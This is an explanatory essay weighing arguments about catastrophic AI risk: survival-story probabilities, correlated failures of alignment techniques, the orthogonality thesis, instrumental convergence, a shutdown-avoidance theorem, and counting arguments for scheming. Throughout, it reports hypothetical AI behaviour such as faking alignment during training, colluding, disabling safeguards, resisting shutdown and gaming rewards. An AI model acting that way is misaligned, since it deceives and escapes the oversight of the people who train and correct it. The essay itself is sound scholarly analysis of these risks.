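### Four ways to survive

A second estimate starts from the ways in which humanity might survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

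- In a technical plateau, the science is too hard and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- In the oversight story, some of these systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

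AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. The three philosophers compare this to tossing four biased coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the previous stories have failed.

One of their imaginary forecasters is an "alignment fan", who gives the stories chances of success of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, in the order above. The chance of destruction is then

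0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or 21.6%.

Now suppose that the alignment fan becomes more optimistic and raises the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.9. The result is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.043, or 4.3%.

The alignment story covers all extremely powerful systems, so the four-fifths fall in risk supports the view that feasible safety means low risk less strongly than it seems to. The story fails if a single company builds one powerful system that wants to destroy humanity and can. Cappelen and colleagues also require humanity to survive for a few thousand years, so later systems count as well. On the scale, a 0.9 chance for this story is a 0.9 chance that everyone uses a safe design and that it stays safe.

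The story also doesn't require the systems to be benevolent. A superintelligence that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would be enough. But the philosophers point out that AI companies would have little use for such a system and would go back to working on one they could exploit.

If the alignment fan learns only that a safe design is feasible, how far the estimate should fall depends on how they arrived at 0.5. Suppose they thought there was a 0.8 chance that people could find and afford a safe design in time, and a 0.625 chance that, if so, every powerful system would be aligned and stay aligned. Multiplying these gives 0.5. On learning that a safe design is feasible, they should raise the chance of alignment to 0.625, which reduces the chance of destruction from 21.6% to 16.2%. Reducing it to 4.3% would take further evidence about what everybody else will build.

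The results depend heavily on the inputs, which Cappelen and colleagues offer as illustrations. The chance of destruction is one in ten thousand if every story is given a 90% chance, and 66% if every story is given 10%. They conclude that someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save humanity must still be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to put the chance of destruction at 5% or less. They doubt that anyone is entitled to the much greater confidence needed to dismiss the risk.

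The alignment fan's 21.6% covers millennia, while Carlsmith's 5% covers only the years to 2070, so the difference does not mean that the alignment fan is four times as worried.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid even if the four stories aren't independent, as long as each figure takes the earlier failures into account. People may choose the figures without doing this. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges facing the stories "structurally independent", but grant that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. AI systems in conflict with humanity are harder to control, and fallible people and equipment weaken both oversight and any attempt to guarantee alignment.

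If the alignment fan's 0.4 for oversight was really a guess about powerful AI in general, and the right figure for powerful AI known to be misaligned is 0.2, the chance of destruction rises from 21.6% to 28.8%.

AI companies do not expect any single alignment technique to make AI safe, so they combine several and hope that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the techniques failing for different reasons. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance is still 10%, and a single technique with a 1% chance of failing would be better than all ten.

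Real techniques presumably lie somewhere between, but even one shared weakness can remove most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose three techniques each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. But if there were an 8% chance that AI systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and this defeated all three techniques, the chance of total failure would be at least 8%, which is 80 times as high.

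Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train their models. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Another replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

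Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail in the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early on to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be little easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training fails to carry over to new situations.

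The two techniques that don't rely on human raters alone have a further weakness, which is that AI systems might collude.

Techniques that avoid most of these weaknesses tend to have a high safety tax, meaning that developers give up performance, money or time to use them. Dung and Mai think the most promising compromise is to combine two techniques with a moderate safety tax. In one, AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, which might expose a model that was faking good behaviour. In the other, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, which might work where debate fails. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two techniques are compatible, and both depend on good behaviour carrying over from training.

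This is a theoretical exercise, and the paper describes it as exploratory. It does not estimate how likely any of the conditions is, so techniques that share five weaknesses may still rarely fail together. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls on finished systems, which might still work when training fails.

If this analysis is even roughly right, though, the techniques that companies can most easily afford are also the ones most likely to fail together, which affects how likely each grade of feasibility is. A forecaster who asks whether people can afford a safe design should therefore ignore the price of today's standard methods, unless there is good reason to think those methods will still work on capable AI.

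## The orthogonality thesis as support for both claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that intelligence by itself would make a machine neither kind nor cruel. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or to making as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, people cannot tell from a capable AI's intelligence alone whether it is safe, and would have to study its design.

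The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent one with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

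The orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligence could have either the extermination of humanity or human flourishing as its final goal. If systems with each of these goals are competent enough to achieve them, then some capable designs are unsafe and some are safe. These two claims are compatible, so the thesis gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The orthogonality thesis does not predict which combinations of intelligence and goals people will build. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that people who could build a superintelligence would find it easy to give it a goal that respects humans. To predict a superintelligence's goals, people would need other evidence. For example, if its designers could give it a lasting goal of their choice, the best clue would be which goal they wanted to give it.

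*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend this modest claim about possibility but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than it is. Optimists can make the same mistake by inferring that the superintelligence we build will be benevolent because a benevolent one is possible.

### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that takes twenty years to look up. His argument starts with ideal agents, then moves to human-level AI and finally to superintelligence.

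The first step uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that collects as much reward as possible. It works the same way whatever earns the reward, so it can have any measurable goal. AIXI could never exist, because no computer could carry out its calculations. But Armstrong imagines giving such an agent a goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist and would pursue that goal effectively. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to say that the ideal agent would fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it had a million years, huge resources and every reason to try.

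In the second step, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had. These include the goals of saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. For stranger goals, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Programmers could recreate this threat within one AI by having a simple program measure progress towards the goal G and erase the intelligent part if it did not make enough.

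Superintelligence is the hardest case, because people would probably reach it through repeated improvement, and that process might always lead to the same few goals. Armstrong finds this unlikely, because the process would have to lead to those goals even when its designers knew about the problem and did everything they could to prevent it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be at chess before it started feeding the hungry.

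He also describes an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligence with goal G. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore claim that nobody can build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

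For AI that people could build, Armstrong argues only that high intelligence constrains goals very little. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for these systems, but his argument still makes it hard to reject.

His argument is stronger for some goals than for others. The gunman method needs a program that can tell whether the AI is achieving its goal. A program can easily count paperclips, but nobody knows how to write one that measures whether people are flourishing. The argument that a benevolent superintelligence is possible therefore depends more on his point about human goals. Kind people exist, so an AI with similar goals should be possible too.

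### Pinker and Bostrom on the same premise

In 2015 the website Edge.org asked nearly 200 public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), the question mentioned Bostrom and superintelligence. In his answer, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker separates intelligence from goals, as Bostrom does, writing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". But he concludes that fears of computers running amok are a waste of emotional energy.

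Pinker thinks that people who imagine machines seizing power are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Humans have despots and serial killers because natural selection shaped a particular species of primate, and machines have no such history. Bostrom makes the same point about human virtues. Social animals may evolve loyalty to their group or a concern for their reputation, but an artificial mind need not have either.

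Both points are correct, and together they imply that people can infer neither cruelty nor kindness from intelligence alone. Bostrom's warning that people cannot take good behaviour for granted needs no further premise. Pinker's conclusion that there is little to fear is much stronger, and he needs at least three more premises:

- Engineers will build in safeguards as they go, as they do with table saws and space heaters.
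- AI will progress slowly enough for people to correct it at every stage.
- An AI system would have no reason to disable its safeguards.

The first premise is a version of the feasibility claim and adds that people will use the safe designs. The second is a forecast. Pinker wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always had been, and that there would be plenty of time.

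He bases the third on the separation of goals from intelligence, asking why a machine would want to disable its safeguards. But a machine that doesn't have power as a goal might still disable a safeguard that kept it from achieving some other goal.

Bostrom also needs more than the thesis to conclude that the danger is serious. He adds that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources, and that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human values. Someone could accept the thesis while rejecting both of these claims.

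*Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, replies to Pinker's argument. It mainly answers Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had quoted Pinker to argue that AI was no existential threat. Torres says that no serious expert worries about an evil or alpha-male AI. Torres argues that construction workers destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they want houses where the ants live and are far more powerful. A machine can also do harm without emotions, as a bulldozer can wreck a city if somebody wedges its throttle open.

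This is a good answer to the question of why a machine would want to harm people, but a weaker one to Pinker's other premises, because ants did not design the construction workers or test them first. In reply to Shermer's version of the slow-progress premise, Torres argues that AI systems, unlike technologies such as cars, might design better versions of themselves, and that the improvement could then become explosive. Torres grants that nobody knows how probable this is. The disagreement with Pinker is therefore largely about whether people will have time to make AI safe, which the orthogonality thesis cannot settle.

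### Whether a superintelligence would question its goals

Some critics reject the way the case for risk uses the thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that case as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. The two philosophers object that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals the agent has. The philosophers accept each premise in its own sense, but deny that the conclusion follows.

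Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because humans can question their goals. Someone raised to count sand might eventually wonder whether it was worth doing, and a machine far better than humans at virtually everything should be able to wonder about that too.

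If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous version would have to think more widely and realise, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think of this but could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

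In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the machine could have both thoughts, but only the first would change what it does. He argues that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals when it considers changing its own, and the standard it has is its present goal. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result, and its present goal will nearly always lead to more.

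He describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises a mountain of paperclips if the machine agrees. The machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström explains that the line is not arbitrary, because robbing the bank is a means to the machine's goal, while deciding that Go is unimportant is not. But he assumes that a superintelligence would have a stable final goal, and he admits that this makes his defence of the thesis a little circular. Humans often change their goals, he thinks because they don't clearly know what they want. A superintelligence with a more humanlike mind might change its goals too.

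If Müller and Cannon are right, a well-known argument for the threat claim fails, but the claim could still be true. They say that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if people designed or used it badly. Their view also would not make safe design easier. If reasoning could lead a superintelligence to stop wanting paperclips, it might also lead it to stop wanting what is good for people, so designers could not rely on it to keep the good goals they gave it.

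### If intelligence brought benevolence

A superintelligence that revised its goals would become safer only if it revised them for the better. Some people expect this because they think there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover and obey. Häggström, who is sceptical, points out that this view combines the claims that an objectively true morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it is enough to make the agent act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims.

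Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if fully rational agents would always understand morality and act on it, because an agent can be intelligent in his sense without being fully rational. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. A machine might similarly be superb at planning without understanding morality.

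Even if a superintelligence would always discover and obey the true morality, concluding that all capable AI is safe requires two further premises. One is that AI systems would gain this moral insight before they could cause a catastrophe. Moral insight might require far more intelligence than causing a catastrophe does, in which case the systems in between would be capable and still dangerous.

The other is that the true morality favours human survival. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers that the right thing to do might be to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would rearrange all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so it would kill everyone.

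This possibility makes it risky for optimists to rely on the view that intelligence brings morality. On that view, if the true morality protects people, every AI intelligent enough to learn and obey it is safe without special engineering. But if it requires human extinction, all of those systems are unsafe, and engineers could not fix the problem by giving them different goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee safety, but it remains possible to build a superintelligence that cares about people, whatever the true morality turns out to be.

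Superintelligences might also settle on one of a few goals, whichever is closest to the goal they started with, a suggestion Häggström credits to Armstrong. In that case, designers could not choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start a system close to a good one.

Nobody knows whether intelligence leads to benevolence, so Häggström treats the question as one more uncertainty in the estimate of risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that it does and that all capable AI is therefore safe. If they put the risk at 20% otherwise, their overall estimate should be 18%. They would have to be almost certain of several contested philosophical claims to reach a very low estimate for this reason alone.

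### Machines that misread their instructions

Another objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand what people want. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, considers an AI that is told by its programmers to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore finds the story incoherent because the machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet it believes that benevolence could mean doing something violent to people against their will.

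He thinks such stories assume that the machine never doubts a conclusion once it has reached it, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that the drip resulted from a design error, the story could continue only if the machine replied that it didn't care. Loosemore expects that it would instead notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh many weak considerations together, as human brains do. He thinks this would make it safe.

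One reply is that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. It need not believe that people want the drip. It can agree that its programmers made a mistake when they wrote its goal and still have that goal, so it has no false belief to correct. Similarly, people still like cake after they learn that a taste for sugar evolved when food was scarce.

Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine that already wants to do what its programmers intended, because such a machine would take their protests as evidence that it had misunderstood them. But the programmers have to give it this goal before it becomes too powerful to correct. They cannot leave the whole job of making it safe to the machine, since only a machine that already cared about safety would do it.

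Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, warns that even an instruction to check with the programmers could go wrong. A machine that had to maximise their satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains instead of improving the code. Loosemore objects that a machine told to ask before acting would not rewire anyone's brain first. They seem to have different programs in mind. A strict rule against acting without permission would forbid the rewiring, but a goal of maximising approval would give the machine a reason to do it. The machine's safety therefore still depends on how people design it, and Loosemore's argument was supposed to remove that dependence.

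He also points out that about seven billion people already have the kind of intelligence he favours, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the rigid, logical kind he thinks these stories assume. This is a fair criticism of predictions that treat one design as inevitable. But con artists are people too, and they are often very good at understanding what their victims want while intending to cheat them.

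If Loosemore's whole argument succeeded, any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous would correct its makers' mistakes for them. The feasibility claim would then be true, since making AI safe would take engineers hardly any effort, and the King Midas story would no longer support the threat claim. An AI could still do terrible things for makers who wanted them, but that is misuse. If he is right only about machines that already want to do what their makers intended, he has described one way a capable design could be safe.

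## From possible dangerous designs to probable ones

People who think the threat is grave need reasons to expect that somebody will build a dangerous design, and the orthogonality thesis does not provide any.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised this problem with Yudkowsky in 2016. He had asked people who lose sleep over one possible disaster why it frightened them more than the others. Yudkowsky replied with four statements and asked which of them he denied. In brief:

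- Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
- An AI need not hate people to hurt them, since it could use their atoms for something else.
- There is a possibility that AIs will gain abilities very rapidly or become far more capable than people.
- Together, these points make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

Caplan, in *So Far*, agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that an indifferent AI could hurt people. He rejected the statement about rapid gains "at least in spirit", because taken literally it claims only a possibility, and almost anything is possible. He wanted an unconditional probability with a time frame. He also denied that the conclusion followed. Since no species is automatically nice, humans included, he thought the argument needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found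 this plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, which is a worry about misuse.

In a comment below Caplan's post, Yudkowsky agreed that "only probabilities matter" but gave no figure for catastrophe. On timing, he recalled that two years before overseeing the first nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi had thought net energy from nuclear power was 50 years away. When Yudkowsky tried to infer a forecast from his own plans, he got 8 to 40 years. He was more definite about what would come next, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life were going on as usual two years after an AI could pass for human in an hour's conversation that tested every human ability.

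Another commenter did estimate the risk, giving each of the four statements a 50% chance and multiplying them to get about 6%. He concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about, although few people would board a plane with a 6% chance of crashing.

Yudkowsky thinks disaster is likely because he believes aligning a superintelligence is unusually hard. He compares it to three other engineering tasks. A rocket undergoes far greater stresses than a bridge, so the care that keeps a bridge standing is not enough to keep a rocket from exploding. A probe to Neptune has to work the first time, because nobody can send it a fix if its antenna fails. Designers of secret codes have to expect intelligent opponents to search for every loophole.

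These comparisons explain how alignment could be very hard, but they don't measure how hard it is. The comparison with codes also applies only after something has gone wrong, because by Yudkowsky's account a correctly aligned AI would not look for loopholes. He lists several discoveries that would explain a good outcome, including that the problem was "far easier than it currently looks". Good evidence of that would count against his forecast by his own reasoning.

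### From "not provably safe" to "probably fatal"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had made a similar complaint six years earlier. He had once been director of research at the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became MIRI. When he described his plans for a general AI, its supporters told him that building one without a proof of its friendliness amounted to killing everybody. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that he could find no clear argument for this anywhere, so he constructed one himself:

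- A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself suddenly and enormously, in what he calls a hard takeoff.
- Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

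He thought the argument made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the others. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after a gradual approach that people would notice. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI was to end well.

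The claim about provable friendliness is the weakest of the four, because a design can be safe without anyone having a proof. Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was feasible. Any proof would assume a theory of physics that scientists might later revise, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. Someone who accepted the Scary Idea would have to conclude from these doubts that anyone who built advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The doubts did not alarm Goertzel, because he thought unproven designs might well be safe.

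He proposed instead to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behaviour, and then decide whether to continue or pause. This answers the claim that disaster is highly likely but does not show that it is unlikely, since he admitted he could not estimate the chance.

### A large but bounded difficulty

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) makes the more moderate claim that people can build a friendly AI, because the orthogonality thesis allows an AI to have friendly goals, but that doing so takes more work than building an unfriendly one. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, calls this the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness".

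The extra work has two parts. One is choosing the right goals, where MIRI thinks there is little room for error. Dialling nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to him. Similarly, an AI with almost all human values but a much weaker dislike of boredom might fill the galaxy with copies of a single pleasant experience.

The other part is keeping those goals intact while the AI rewrites itself, perhaps a billion times. A very intelligent AI would take care to preserve its goals. But a cruder program might start improving itself before it was intelligent enough to do this, for example by making random changes to its own code and keeping those that worked. A friendly AI therefore has to be better at rewriting itself than the simplest AI that could set off an intelligence explosion.

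Since the extra work is "bounded" in the lemma, safe design is possible, and the argument for danger depends on that work being "large". If it took a company only an afternoon, the lemma would give little cause for concern. MIRI gave reasons to expect far more work than that but did not measure it. Its reasons about self-modification concern an AI that rewrites its own code, so they apply less directly to a model whose makers train it, test it and then leave it unchanged.

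### Means that suit many goals

A builder who skips the extra work would get an AI with the wrong goals, but wrong goals need not be dangerous. The usual reason to expect harm from most wrong goals is instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. For example, an agent would need matter and energy to fill a galaxy with either happy beings or paperclips.

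The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers tend to run together:

- Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but most arguments for instrumental convergence support only the claim that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. MIRI similarly concedes that an AI that loved people would not want to break them apart for spare atoms.

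Misalignment comes in degrees, so dangerous designs could be improbable even if misaligned ones are common. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned on many definitions. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

Researchers have examples of AI learning the wrong thing. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed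 up the research. It said it would not, giving moral reasons.

The exchange is good evidence that the model could recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would act on it.

Some philosophers defend the stronger claims. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), critics object that moderate power is often enough, that an agent may do better by working directly on its goal, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. The paper answers that many goals are open-ended, so extreme power would serve them better than moderate power. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources, unlike one that wants only a thousand. The paper concludes that people should at least take the argument seriously.

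*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes Thorstad's objections, and similar ones by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, as mainly negative. Thorstad and Gallow find too little support for the kind of power-seeking that would lead to catastrophe, but they don't show that AI won't seek power. A reader who accepts their objections should drop this reason for a high estimate of the risk and look at any other evidence.

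### A theorem about shutdown

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to show mathematically that dangerous designs are probable, not just possible. They considered an agent that learns from rewards. A reward function assigns a number to every state the agent can be in, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Training covers only some of the states. Many reward functions would therefore produce ideal behaviour throughout training but differ in the rewards they assign to other states. Krakovna and Kramar call these functions training-compatible.

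The agent then enters a new situation from which it can reach only states that it never visited in training. It can shut down or carry on. In the simplest version, it makes this choice in a state called New. Shutting down takes it to Off, and carrying on takes it to Loop, where it can stay for ever.

The agent collects the reward for Off once, but it collects the reward for Loop at every step. It also cares less about later rewards. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Staying in Loop is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … times the reward for Loop. This sum is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so the agent shuts down only if the reward for Off is more than ten times the reward for Loop. (Both rewards start one step after the choice, so that delay makes no difference to the comparison.)

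| Reward for Off | Reward for Loop | Value of shutting down | Value of carrying on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 10 | Shut down |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 200 | Carry on |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 40 | Carry on |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 50 | Carry on |

Swapping the two rewards in the top row gives the row below it and reverses the agent's choice. The swap affects only states outside training, so both reward functions fit the training equally well. The same swap turns every function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. But some functions that favour carrying on still do so after the swap, as the bottom two rows show. Functions that favour shutdown therefore can't be in the majority.

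More states like Loop make the result more lopsided, because the high reward for Off can be swapped with the reward for each of them. If there are n such states, every reward function that favours shutdown has n different counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the functions favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is half when n is 1 and nine-tenths when n is 9.

The result assumes that no reward is negative. If Off were worth −2 and Loop −1, the agent would receive a total of −2 by shutting down and −10 by carrying on, so it would shut down. It would also shut down if the two rewards were swapped.

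The theorem only compares numbers of reward functions, so nothing so far implies that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown. To get a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible function. If training instead made the function in the top row 99 times as likely as its partner in the second, the swap would still work, but an agent that had learned one of these two functions would have a 99% chance of shutting down.

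### What training rules out

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects mainly to the assumption that all reward functions consistent with an agent's past behaviour are equally likely. He imagines a person who comes across an unattended albino snake and could walk away, steal it or use it to scare children. They have never been in this situation before, but they will probably walk away, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. Adding more bad options would hardly change this. If the assumption held, the chance that they would walk away could be no more than half and would fall with every option added.

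He argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is. A model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, and a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour an unfamiliar one. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of a goal among their simplifying assumptions, and ask for research on how likely those assumptions are to hold. They don't claim that situations like the ones they describe are common, or that the agent's behaviour in them would be catastrophic.

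Their own example supports both sides to some extent. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had coincided in training, so training had not determined which goal the agent learned. But as a commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agent did not learn a bizarre rule that fitted all of those episodes, although it still could have.

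Thorstad makes a second objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what would happen if nobody pressed its off switch will try to stop people pressing it. Thorstad replies that being asked to stop gives an AI that cares about people's wishes a new reason to do so. Similarly, his dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would do serious harm.

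Thornley argues that it would be hard to make an AI that always does what people want. Thorstad accepts that AI will not always obey, but thinks this is far from showing that an AI would cause a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop. As an analogy, he says that his dog does not always obey him but will not eat him.

Thorstad is right that the difficulty of achieving perfect obedience doesn't imply a high chance of catastrophe. The dog example is less reassuring as a guide to AI, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and can usually restrain a disobedient one easily. Thorstad mostly asks for better evidence. He thinks current tests of shutdown behaviour are too limited to support the pessimists, and warns that overestimating the problem could lead developers to accept a needless safety tax, for example by training agents to be neutral about when they shut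 down.

### Counting schemers

Krakovna and Kramar's reasoning is a precise form of a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities lead to it. Carlsmith uses looser versions in a report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its makers' aims so that it can pursue its own later. In his strict version, an AI that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. A schemer can have almost any goal, because it will behave well in training for the sake of that goal. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well, and other things being equal, training is likely to produce a schemer.

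Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that AI can't learn arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 problems adding two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. Any set of answers to the other 99,999,008 problems is consistent with the training data, and almost all of these sets are badly wrong. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but in practice such networks learn to add.

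Tom Goldstein and his colleagues deliberately trained neural networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on others. Many of these bad networks were close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training is a clear case of a process that usually gives good results even though most of the possible results are bad.

Belrose and Pope blame the inference from possible dangerous designs to probable ones on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice to be fair. Applied to the angles at which a falling die could come to rest, it would make every angle equally likely, but a die almost never lands on a corner.

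Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he found a weaker, "hazy" version of the counting argument more compelling. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still do well in training, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them. He doesn't claim that all the ways are equally likely, and he admits that the argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that there are also many ways for a network to memorise its training examples and fail on everything else, and that this would once have seemed an equally good reason to worry.

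They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming cannot justify a figure that low, because it only removes a reason to expect scheming. They do give a few reasons to expect that scheming won't arise. For instance, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. These reasons are brief, and they would have to be very strong to support odds of a thousand to one against scheming.

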